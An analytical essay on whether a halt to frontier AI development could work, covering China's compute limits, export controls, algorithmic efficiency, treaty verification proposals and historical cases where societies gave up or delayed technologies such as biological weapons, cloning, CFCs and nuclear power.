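The best recent measurement of that limit is an estimate of the computing power at Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimate that it equals 81,000 H100s, about 7% of the computing power of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The true figure could be between 36,000 and 141,000, but even the upper figure is only about an eighth of Colossus 2. Cottier and Bye also searched China's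 main data-centre hubs and found just two sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

Chinese developers have also struggled to use the domestic chips they can get. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they never completed a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* also reports that Huawei's chips delayed DeepSeek's next model. That may be changing. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by the delivery company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. If the claim is right, Huawei's immature software still makes training harder but no longer prevents it.

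The controls have had serious failures, though. In the worst known case, described in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), TSMC made about 3 million chip dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, for a Chinese company acting for Huawei. RAND estimates that their combined computing power equals that of about a million Nvidia H100 chips, more than Huawei's output for 2026. By comparison, smugglers had typically moved tens of thousands of chips, although American prosecutors have since charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.

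American export law leaves another large gap because it covers the sale of a chip but not remote access to it, so a Chinese company can rent banned chips in another country. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites a report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models this way in Southeast Asia. The trade site ServerNews (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts China's remote access to foreign computing power at a million H100-equivalents this year and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. On these figures, Chinese developers can rent about as much computing power abroad as Huawei makes in a year at home. The US government could also let China buy the chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million of Nvidia's H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

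Anthropic argues in its paper that these problems can be fixed. In its view, Chinese labs have the talent, energy and data they need, but not enough computing power or money to buy more. They keep up by smuggling or renting American chips and by distilling American models. If the United States and its allies closed both routes now, they might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, up from an average of seven months in recent years.

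Anthropic offers this as a possibility, not a forecast, and it would profit if its Chinese competitors fell behind. But a lead that long would considerably weaken the argument about replacement. If each year of delay removes 20% of the risk, as in the earlier illustrations, and the Chinese builder arrives seven months later, a permanent American halt does harm when that builder is more than 14% more dangerous. The threshold rises to 25% for a 12-month delay and 56% for a 24-month delay. The United States could also pause for a year or more and still be ahead when it resumed. Anthropic presents the lead mainly as a way for democracies to set the rules, and says much less about using it to slow down.

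### How better algorithms weaken a limit on chips

Every year developers find ways to train an equally good model with less computation. If they keep doing so, a limit on chips that stops a dangerous project today won't stop it for long.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, have one of the better estimates of how fast this happens. They used scores from 38 benchmarks to put 179 models on a single scale of capability, C, and then assumed that

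C = k ln F + b

where F is the number of operations used in training, k is how much a model gains from more computation, and b is the quality of the algorithms. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, since Meta trained all the models in each generation in much the same way. The average was 0.168. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

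The best models gained 0.55 points a year in total. So if training runs stopped growing, better algorithms alone might sustain a little over half that pace.

The factor of six is very uncertain. It is four, five or twenty depending on which generation of Llama is used for k, and the full range runs from one (no improvement) to fifty. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) cites older work on image recognition, which found that the computation needed halved every nine months, or fell about 2.5-fold a year.

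Suppose that training some dangerous model takes 10²⁶ operations today. If that number fell sixfold each year, training would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations next year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ the year after. The last column below shows how many H100s could train the model in three months, if each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

| Yearly gain | Operations needed in two years | H100s needed for three months |
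|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ | 33,000 |
| 4-fold | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 2,000 |
| 6-fold | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 900 |
| 20-fold | 2.5 × 10²³ | 80 |

A limit could plausibly catch anyone with 33,000 chips. Catching everyone with 900 is much harder, and catching everyone with 80 is harder still, because 80 chips would fit in a small server room.

The starting figure of 10²⁶ operations is realistic. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December 2026, gives data on how Anthropic's models have improved. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and he credited rapid algorithmic progress. On paper, Horinger, with 7% of Colossus 2's power, could complete a training run of that size in about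 five weeks. But Chinese developers lack enough chips to run thousands of experiments and serve customers at the same time.

A day after Kaplan's post, a forum user called backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called it "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" does not rule out that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10²⁶ operations. He guesses that repeating Fable 5 would take about that many even with this year's better methods. If the dangerous abilities appear only in models well beyond Fable, the limit will stay useful for longer than backslashN fears.

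The example may also exaggerate what a small actor could do. Many algorithmic improvements help only in large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which one technique makes a run of 10²⁰ operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient. Ho and colleagues had to assume that the gain is the same at every scale because they lacked the data to test this. If much of the sixfold gain comes from techniques that work best on huge clusters, someone with 900 chips will get less than the table shows.

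The small actor also needs to know the algorithms. Leading companies keep their best ones secret, and finding new ones takes a lot of computing power because researchers have to test their ideas. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli 2026) uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. In that model, a team as good as a leading lab's, but with a hundredth of the chips, would progress about an eighth as fast. To match the pace in the table, the small actor would have to steal the algorithms or wait for somebody to publish them.

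Anthropic defends export controls by arguing that algorithms multiply whatever computing power a developer has, so a better algorithm helps the side with more chips at least as much as the side with fewer. This is a good argument if the aim is to stay ahead, but a weak one if the aim is to keep a certain kind of AI from existing. A hidden project only has to reach the dangerous level, and its position relative to other developers doesn't matter if they have all stopped.

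### What inspectors could check

An agreement would start with the chips. Because so few factories make them, inspectors could count what leaves TSMC and the memory makers, record each chip's serial number and visit data centres to check that the chips are where the owner says. They could catch a diversion as large as Huawei's 3 million dies fairly easily, but small diversions would be harder to catch. The 33,000 H100s in the table are about 0.14% of Nvidia's output for this year, and 900 are about 0.004%. Counting memory stacks as a cross-check would miss the half of Huawei's current chips that use slower memory. Inspectors would also have to track down the millions of chips that companies already own.

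Large data centres are hard to hide. Cottier and Bye estimated the size of the Horinger data centre from commercial satellite pictures. They measured the rooftop cooling equipment, which limits how much heat a building can shed and so how much power its computers can draw. They left out one zone because it had too few cooling towers for AI chips. They could tell that buildings were running from what looked like water vapour in one picture and the blurred blades of moving fans in another. But their estimate has a fourfold range, and pictures of a roof don't show what the chips are computing. Horinger needs about 170 megawatts. At the same efficiency, 900 H100s would need about 2 megawatts, which many ordinary industrial buildings use.

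Inspectors need access to the developer to learn what the chips are doing. The AI Futures Project proposes that companies log every job with the chip-hours it used, sort the jobs into categories such as research and customer service, and let an independent auditor check the result. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that almost any limit on AI research short of switching off the chips depends on such reports, because the obvious way to cheat is to do the forbidden work on chips that nobody is watching. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose using the reports to enforce a 15% cap on the share of computing power used to make AI more capable. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (a very rapid rise in ability as AI improves itself) by a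 year.

On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen concede that the basic version isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, since companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They think stricter auditing could reduce the error to about 6%. That is accurate enough to tell whether a company has cut the share of its chips used for research from 64% to 20%, but not to enforce a ban on large training runs. If the 6% applies to all of a company's chips, a company with a site like Colossus 2 could hide about 68,000 H100s, enough for 10²⁶ operations in six weeks.

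Inspectors could also measure the models. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any further training. Kaplan likes loss as a research tool but sees problems with using it as a limit, because it doesn't reflect what a model learns after pretraining. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own index of capability. A developer at the limit could keep improving its models through later training, which Kaplan thinks might make them harder to align. Anthropic would rather combine several measures, including how well a model can evade monitoring and how much of the research AI is doing. Embedded evaluators would be well placed to make these measurements.

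### What the treaty proposals require

Two detailed proposals take nearly opposite views of algorithms. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, published a draft treaty in November 2025. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, and restrict research into better algorithms. The arithmetic above shows why the thresholds are set so far below the scale of Colossus 2. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to do 10²⁴ operations. But if algorithms kept improving sixfold a year, after four years the same 16 chips could match today's 10²⁶-operation run in under five months. A treaty that limited chips but not research would have to keep lowering its threshold, and would eventually require inspections of university departments.

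*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, describes Plan A, in which the United States and China would agree to delay superintelligence until 2040 and make all AI research public. They would also accept "mutually assured compute destruction", apparently meaning that each could destroy the other's data centres if the deal collapsed. Publishing all research would let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, prevent any country from building a secret lead in algorithms, and let outside researchers check the safety work. But it would also give any hidden project the best methods. As backslashN understands the plan, publishing is safe only while inspectors are monitoring every cluster big enough to exploit the research, so Kaplan's disclosure is a bigger problem for Plan A than for MIRI's treaty. MIRI's treaty has a different weakness, because it would require governments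 to police what researchers work on, and ideas are much harder to detect than chips.

Anthropic's precedent for verification is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, but limits on missiles were much easier to verify than limits on AI would be. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the treaty in 1987 and agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692. Each side gave the other a list of its missiles and bases, allowed inspections at short notice, and let foreign inspectors live beside one of its missile factories for 13 years to check what left it.

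Inspectors could watch a chip factory's gate much as they watched missile factories under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, but monitoring the chips after they left would be harder. The treaty banned a whole class of missile, so finding even one in the wrong place proved cheating. AI chips have many legitimate uses, so inspectors would need to know what millions of them were doing. The missile inspections also ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia in 2014 of having tested a banned missile. That dispute lasted five years, while a hidden training run on 33,000 H100s would take three months.

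## Technologies that societies gave up or delayed

Governments and scientists have sometimes given up a technology without inspectors to check on them, and occasionally while a rival carried on. If this happens often, it is a mistake to assume that somebody always builds a useful technology. The details of these cases also give some idea of how rivals behave when one side stops.

### How researchers look for restraint

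In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) lists technologies that she guesses would be very valuable but that people have pursued far more slowly than they could have, out of concern for safety or ethics. They include nuclear power, fracking, genetically modified food and human cloning. American regulators, for example, banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium kills about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Grace also cites penicillin, which was delayed although nobody opposed it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. She concludes that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people commonly think.

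Her research group, AI Impacts, applies a stricter test in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. It counts only cases in which somebody could expect to gain a lot from a technology but held back because it would harm others. The researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking around and searching published work. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three that they have investigated: nuclear power, geoengineering, and "challenge trials", which test a vaccine by deliberately infecting volunteers.

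Spraying particles into the stratosphere to cool the planet, a form of geoengineering, could be worth $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century and would cost $1–10 billion a year, according to AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023). Most climate scientists and some environmental groups oppose research on the idea, so nobody has shown that the risks are small, and large countries therefore hold back. A taboo like this may depend on very few people. After Paul Crutzen, a prominent climate scientist, published a paper on the idea in 2006, the number of papers on it rose more than twentyfold within two years, according to *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023).

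Korzekwa thinks the biggest reason to doubt these studies is that it isn't clear who would have received the gains. Challenge trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives, but Pfizer might have earned about the same either way. The officials who approve medical trials also have little reason to take risks, because they get the blame if something goes wrong and hardly any credit for the lives an early vaccine saves. Russia and China relaxed some rules and approved vaccines before Western countries did. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* describes those vaccines as less effective, so the more cautious countries don't seem to have lost much by waiting.

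Matthijs Maas, a researcher in AI governance, has collected about 160 candidate cases of technologies that people delayed, held back or abandoned for any reason. The cases in his essay *Paths Untaken* (2022) range from a 250-year firearms ban in Japan to Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Maas estimates that states abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered. He concludes that the record of restraint is imperfect but better than one would predict from rational self-interest, and often better than people expected at the time.

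Maas acknowledges that many of the cases need more work, and some of his explanations are doubtful. He suggests that Americans turned away from electric cars in the early 1900s because petrol cars seemed more masculine and appealed to people who wanted to go touring. But the batteries of the time stored so little energy that this limitation may explain most of the shift. Such a case provides little evidence about whether a rival will replace an AI developer that stops. The relevant cases are those in which someone gave up a technology that others were able to build and had some reason to want.

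### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969, Nixon renounced biological weapons on behalf of the United States (*Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, 1969). He did not require other nations to do the same, though he hoped they would follow. The Pentagon had used a version of the argument about rivals. According to Time's *Defense*, it insisted that it had to match what the Soviet Union could do, and Nixon overruled it.

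Under President Nixon, the United States gave up a working arsenal of biological weapons. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* describes bomblets and spray tanks filled with anthrax, tularemia and other agents, stored in refrigerated bunkers in Arkansas. The programme had only just reached fruition after 25 years, but a six-month government review had found that the weapons offered no compelling military advantage. Carl Shulman, one of the three researchers behind *Racing to the precipice*, thinks unilateral arms reductions can be a great gesture of good faith if they leave a deterrent in place, but he would oppose NATO scrapping all its nuclear weapons at once (in a reply to Sharpe (2025), in *What if we just…didn’t build AGI?*). By that standard, Nixon's decision gave up little security, because the United States still had its nuclear weapons.

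It also helped to produce a treaty. Britain, which had already ended its own programme, had proposed a ban on biological weapons, but Canada was the only other country to support it before Nixon did. The Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in 1975, and nearly 190 countries now belong to it. However, the American and Soviet negotiators had cut a ban on research and a system of on-site inspections from the British draft.

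At the end of 1971, while diplomats were finishing the treaty banning biological weapons, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its own programme. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) counts 40 to 50 facilities, which could have started making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of being ordered to. According to CISSM, a security research centre at the University of Maryland, a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat used genetic engineering to develop strains that had never existed in nature. A senior scientist defected in 1989 and told the British and Americans about the programme. George H. W. Bush, Margaret Thatcher and their officials then pressed Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister as many as fifteen times to end it, without success. Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992. Three Russian military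 laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg wrote.

The Soviet Union carried on in secret after the United States stopped, but it is much less clear that it did so because the United States stopped. The Soviet programme dated from 1928, when no other country had one. Leitenberg also finds that almost every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed something already visible in the American programme before 1969, and that the Pentagon had carelessly published technical details of its bomblets. This spillover from leader to follower had limits, since the Soviet programme kept growing for years after the American one closed.

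The United States also undermined its own signal. The FBI and the Army had been feeding false information to Soviet intelligence since 1965. After Nixon's announcement, and until 1971, they used a double agent to claim that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive programme. Leitenberg concludes from his interviews with Soviet officials and scientists that the deception did not affect the Soviet decision to violate the convention. According to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), the history he wrote with Raymond Zilinskas suggests that it may have led the Soviet Union to make more anthrax. Both could be true, since whether to cheat and which weapons to make are separate decisions. Soviet leaders who suspected the Americans of cheating could not send inspectors to check.

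The Soviet Union doesn't seem to have gained much from the secret programme. Its delivery systems could have reached Europe, China and Alaska, but not the rest of the United States. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people nearby. Soviet cheating did the United States little harm, mostly because the United States had other ways to deter an attack.

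Other countries may be cheating today. Radio Free Asia's *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program* (2025) reports the US State Department's assessment that North Korea has a dedicated offensive programme. The department's report also raises concerns about research in Russia, China and Iran, according to The Washington Times (2025).

### Pauses in biology

In July 1974, Paul Berg of Stanford and ten other scientists published a letter asking biologists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They worried about giving bacteria genes for antibiotic resistance, or genes from viruses that cause tumours. Berg had already postponed one such experiment of his own. There is no record of anyone breaking the pause. It ended after seven months, when about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and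 agreed to replace it with stricter precautions for riskier experiments.

Those precautions came under more strain than the pause had, because by then a valuable product was in sight. In 1977, a San Francisco team trying to copy the insulin gene used a piece of bacterial DNA the government had not yet certified as safe. In 1978, a Harvard team had to take its work on human insulin to a high-security laboratory in England. The start-up Genentech and its partners succeeded first, using artificial DNA, which was subject to much looser rules. The biologists of 1974 had given up a few months of research when no product was close, and they knew a conference would soon review the decision. It is hard to say how long they would have waited if one of them had been about to make insulin.

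In October 2014, forty years after Berg's letter, the US government responded to several accidents at its laboratories by pausing funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause initially halted 21 projects, but officials later exempted ten. It lasted until December 2017, when a new system for reviewing proposals replaced it. No other country adopted a comparable pause. Researchers in Wuhan kept building hybrid bat coronaviruses, partly with American money, which was allowed because US officials judged that the work fell outside the rules. In May 2025, Donald Trump ordered another halt to federal funding for dangerous research of this type.

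The American pause delayed some experiments by up to three years, but it covered only federal funding. It is weak evidence about what rivals would do, because the government didn't ask other countries to match it in any organised way. Influenza researchers had coordinated better across borders in January 2012, when leading laboratories in several countries agreed to stop work on making bird flu more transmissible. They planned to stop for 60 days but waited a year.

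The most recent attempt is a warning against creating mirror bacteria, which 38 scientists published in *Science* in December 2024. The molecules of these bacteria would be mirror images of those in natural life. Immune systems might fail to recognise them, and so might the viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check. Some of the scientists had been working towards mirror cells and gave up that goal. They thought building one would take at least another decade. Korzekwa argues that scientists have particularly high leverage over a technology at an early stage, and this warning came about as early as one can. The early timing also means that restraint has required very little sacrifice so far, since nobody has yet had to decide against building a mirror bacterium that they were able to make.

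### Cloned and edited babies

In 1997, Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. Within weeks Bill Clinton barred federal funding for human cloning and asked private researchers to hold off. Dozens of countries have since banned human cloning, although the US Congress never passed a national ban. A group called Clonaid announced the birth of a cloned baby in 2002 but never produced evidence. Chinese scientists cloned two monkeys in 2018, so an inability to clone primates no longer explains the lack of a confirmed human clone.

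Grace finds it notable that countries have barely pursued human cloning or genetic manipulation, even without an explicit agreement, since she thinks these would make them more competitive. The advantage from cloning is doubtful. Scientists who cloned monkeys implanted 79 embryos to get two healthy births, and a government that cloned its best physicist would have to raise a baby and wait 25 years. Hardly any parents want a clone either. Cloning is good evidence that people can leave a possible technology alone for nearly 30 years, but few of them have been much tempted to use it.

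Editing embryos is more attractive, because it could prevent inherited diseases. At an international summit in December 2015, the organisers said it would be irresponsible to use edited embryos to start a pregnancy until the method was safe and had broad public support. Three years later, He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited to try to protect them from HIV. A third child with edited genes was born later. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

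A single scientist with a modest budget soon broke the restraint on editing human embryos, but it did not collapse afterwards. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said that he wanted to edit embryos too, and the Russian health ministry called this premature. China tightened its laws. Clinics around the world had the equipment but didn't start offering the service. Parents who carry a genetic disease can usually have doctors test their embryos and choose a healthy one, which leaves less demand for editing. Even so, the American start-up Preventive raised about $30 million from investors in 2025 to study whether editing could be safe.

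The restraint prevented the birth of any edited child for three years, and it still keeps edited children from becoming common. Whether it counts as a success depends on which of these outcomes it was meant to prevent.

### Nuclear power, airliners and spray cans

Nuclear power is a better test of whether people will give up something valuable. AI Impacts estimates that countries that resist it lose $1–10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year. It dates the start of American resistance to as early as 1964, when opponents defeated a proposed plant at Bodega Bay, California. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, the year after Chernobyl, and Italy closed its last reactors in 1990. Germany decided to close its reactors after the Fukushima disaster in 2011 and closed the last of them in 2023.

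In other places, regulation held nuclear power back. Korzekwa writes that safety oversight has made American nuclear plants ten times as expensive to build. Until about 1970, each doubling of nuclear capacity cut the cost of new plants by a constant fraction, as usually happens with a new technology. After that, American costs rose steeply. With fewer plants under construction, engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply, so restrictions on using the technology also slowed its development. Regulation probably isn't the whole explanation, since cheap gas and slower growth in electricity demand also hurt the industry.

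Other countries kept using nuclear power after Italy gave it up. France gets most of its electricity from reactors and sells some of it to Italy, and China is building more reactors than any other country. Italy still removed the risk of an accident at its own plants, because each country's reactors add a separate danger. Korzekwa warns that equal success in restraining AI would not be enough if a single powerful system could endanger the whole world.

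In 1971 the US Congress stopped funding Boeing's supersonic airliner because of its cost, its noise and its possible effects on the atmosphere. Supporters had warned that Europe and the Soviet Union would take the market, and both did later fly supersonic airliners. The Soviet one carried passengers for less than a year. Airlines put only 14 Concordes into service, and Britain and France never recovered what they had spent on developing the plane. The United States was better off for dropping out, even though others went ahead. In 1973 it also reduced the market for these planes by banning civilian supersonic flights over its territory. A country with a large market can therefore affect what a rival gains by carrying on.

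AI Impacts lists chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, as a plausible case that it hasn't investigated. They may be the best example of a profitable product that a few countries restricted first and the rest later gave up. In 1978, four years after two chemists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, the United States banned them from most spray cans. Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps, while most of Europe did much less. In 1987, two years after scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut CFCs and to restrict trade in them with countries that stayed out. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

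Factories in eastern China broke the ban in the 2010s. Scientists detected the extra CFCs in the air and reported them in 2018, and emissions fell soon after. Cheating was much easier to detect than with biological weapons, because the gas drifted to monitoring stations in other countries. Giving up CFCs was also fairly cheap. Spray cans could use other propellants from the start, and by the late 1980s chemical companies were developing substitutes for refrigerators.

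### How rivals responded

| Technology | Who stopped first | Cost to them | Did others follow? | How long it lasted | Who broke it or carried on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Britain, then the United States in 1969 | A working arsenal of doubtful military value | Most countries, by treaty | Still in force | Soviet Union, in secret |
| Recombinant DNA | American biologists, 1974 | A few months of research | Yes, worldwide | 7 months, then safety rules | Nobody on record |
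| CFCs | United States, Sweden and others, 1978 | Modest, thanks to substitutes | Yes, after about a decade | Still in force | Some Chinese factories |
| Human cloning | Many governments, from 1997 | Very little | Yes | Nearly 30 years so far | Nobody on record |
| Edited babies | Scientists and governments in many countries | Some possible treatments | Mostly | 3 years from the 2015 summit to the first known births, and mostly intact since | He Jiankui |
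| Virus experiments | US government, 2014 | Delays to about a dozen projects | No | 3 years | Researchers elsewhere |
| Nuclear power | Parts of the United States, then Italy, Germany and others | Billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year | Some | Decades | France, China and others |
| Supersonic airliners | United States, 1971 | A half-developed plane | No | The US never resumed the project | Britain, France, Soviet Union |
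| Mirror bacteria | Scientists in several countries, 2024 | Very little so far | No known holdouts | 2 years so far | Nobody on record |

Rivals most clearly followed the first actor's restraint in the cases of recombinant DNA and CFCs. Berg's colleagues belonged to a small profession, read the same journals and had to wait only a few months. CFC producers faced trade restrictions if their governments stayed out of the treaty, and they could sell substitutes. In both cases people also agreed about the danger, and further research could strengthen or weaken that belief.

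Biological weapons are the clearest case of a rival exploiting restraint. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning them and used the secrecy it allowed to keep developing them. France and Britain, by contrast, continued with Concorde openly and mostly harmed their own taxpayers. Supporters of Boeing's supersonic airliner correctly predicted that their rivals would continue, but wrongly assumed that such a plane would be profitable.

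Restraint is easy in these cases because hardly anyone wanted human clones and nobody has a product that needs mirror bacteria. The cases are still relevant to AI. Grace puts AI that is very likely to destroy its makers in the same category, though most developers believe their own AI will be extremely useful.

None of these cases involves a leader that gave up something it expected to be hugely profitable or militarily decisive, and then saw a capable rival do the same. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which argues for building the capacity to halt dangerous AI worldwide, accepts that past cases often involved technologies with modest short-term benefits. History therefore doesn't refute Barnett and colleagues' claim about technologies with overwhelming advantages, only the broader claim that nobody ever gives up anything valuable. Some countries restricted nuclear power for decades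 even though it was worth billions of dollars a year to them.

The delays were also much longer than the roughly two months separating the leading AI companies, with the shortest in the table lasting seven months. But nearly all the delays applied to a whole profession or country, so they are better evidence for coordinated restraint, or for a government acting alone, than for a single company stopping.

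### Missing cases

Maas argues that restraint looks rarer than it is because nobody keeps a record of the machines that engineers considered and then dropped. People remember the weapons that states built and the treaties that failed, while weapons that were only planned get little attention. When historians do notice one, they may assume that it could never have worked and that states would otherwise have raced to build it.

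The lists have the opposite bias, because their compilers look for restraint. AI Impacts searches for temptations that somebody resisted, so it leaves out the many that everybody gave in to. European powers promised in 1899 not to use shells filled with poison gas, but both sides used them in the First World War. In 1930 the United States signed a treaty that limited submarine attacks on merchant ships, but it ordered unrestricted submarine warfare within hours of the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor. These promises were about using weapons rather than developing them, but a fair count of restraint would include failures of both kinds.

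Nobody can calculate a success rate from a list of successes without also counting the failures. Suppose that all of Maas's 160 candidates were real successes. The same list would mean that restraint works 80% of the time if people had seriously tried to stop 200 technologies, but only 8% of the time if they had tried to stop 2,000. The list can show that restraint is possible and suggest conditions that help, but a government can't use it to estimate how likely a halt is to succeed.

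A better method is to choose the technologies first and then find out what happened to each. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, do something like this to study how technology affects cooperation between states. They define a set of technologies and record how far the military and civilian uses of each overlap. This avoids picking only the successes. But a researcher can include only technologies that somebody has heard of, so the ones people abandoned early are still missing.

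Some apparent successes may also be undiscovered failures. A list of successful restraint written in the late 1970s could easily have had the Biological Weapons Convention near the top, since few people outside the Soviet Union knew how large its secret weapons programme had become.

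## Whether AI differs from the technologies that were given up

Karpf recalls in *The myth of technological inevitability* that between 1997 and 2002, writers for WIRED magazine routinely argued that human cloning was the future and that everyone should get used to it. Nobody has yet produced a confirmed human clone. People who think AI can't be stopped can accept this example and most of the others, but reply that AI has features the abandoned technologies lacked.

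### Profits and sunk investment

Barnett and colleagues, the founders of Mechanize, accept that societies have held back nuclear power and cloning, but point out that nuclear power had good substitutes and that cloning would take decades to pay off. AI companies earn money from a new model within weeks, and customers often have no good substitute for it. Korzekwa, who studies past restraint, likewise expects companies to capture AI's value more easily than anyone could capture that of nuclear power or geoengineering.

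No earlier case offered the people who held back profits as large and quick as AI does, though medicine comes closest. A company with a promising drug may expect to earn billions from it, yet it spends years on trials before selling it. Its competitors have to do the same, so it doesn't fall behind by waiting. In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, a supplement to their book on superintelligence, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use medicine, housing and nuclear power to show that societies can hold back valuable things (too much, in their view). But drug regulators mainly delay sales, and a similar rule for AI would not stop a company from training a dangerous model and using it internally.

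Investors have also bet heavily on AI already. In July 2026, Axios reported that roughly 40% of the American stock market was tied to AI and that a record third of American wealth was in those shares. The figures are loose, since many of these companies have other profitable businesses, but a government that halted progress could still wipe out part of the savings of millions of voters.

Fossil fuels are the nearest match to AI, and restraint has mostly failed with them. Governments agreed in 1992 to prevent dangerous climate change, but the world now burns more coal, oil and gas than it did then. The companies that gave up CFCs had far less at stake than fossil fuel companies do.

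A halt could require less sacrifice if it left existing products alone. Peter Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a system in which governments ban large training runs but let people keep using today's models. (He works at MIRI and is not the Barnett who co-founded Mechanize.) This would protect AI companies' current revenue, but not the part of their share prices that depends on better models. He also expects restraint to require more sacrifice as businesses, armies and ordinary people come to depend on AI.

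### Military value and the advantage of coming first

Barnett and colleagues consider nuclear weapons the real test, because they have no substitute and many countries built them despite efforts to limit them. Scharre and Lamberth (2022) partly agree. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, they find that military value is the most important influence on whether states want to restrict a weapon, and that many successful bans cover weapons that were not very effective. They think chemical weapons are an exception. Gas is useful even when it kills nobody, because it forces the enemy to fight in masks, but most states have refrained from using it, partly for fear that the enemy would reply in kind. Many states still kept stockpiles, however, and a promise not to use an AI would not be enough if training it is itself dangerous.

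Nuclear weapons also spread much less than people expected. Eighty years after the first test, only nine countries have them. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* treats them as a counterexample to the belief that powerful technologies always spread widely. But many of the countries that held back could rely on a nuclear-armed ally, and none of them was leading in the development of nuclear weapons. Their restraint gives reason to hope that a third country wouldn't build frontier AI if the United States and China stopped, but much less reason to hope that those two would stop.

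The leading nuclear powers once paused their efforts to improve their weapons. In November 1958, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing while they negotiated a ban. France, which had not joined them, tested its first bomb in February 1960, but the other three held off until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. The pause lasted almost three years without inspectors, although all three countries already had nuclear bombs when it began.

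AI might also give whoever builds it first a permanent advantage, for example by improving itself too quickly for anyone else to catch up. A nationwide missile shield would have come close to this during the Cold War, since its owner could have attacked without fearing retaliation. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up such shields, and the treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. The comparison is imperfect because neither side knew how to build a shield that worked. None of the technologies that were given up offered a lasting advantage that people widely believed someone was about to gain.

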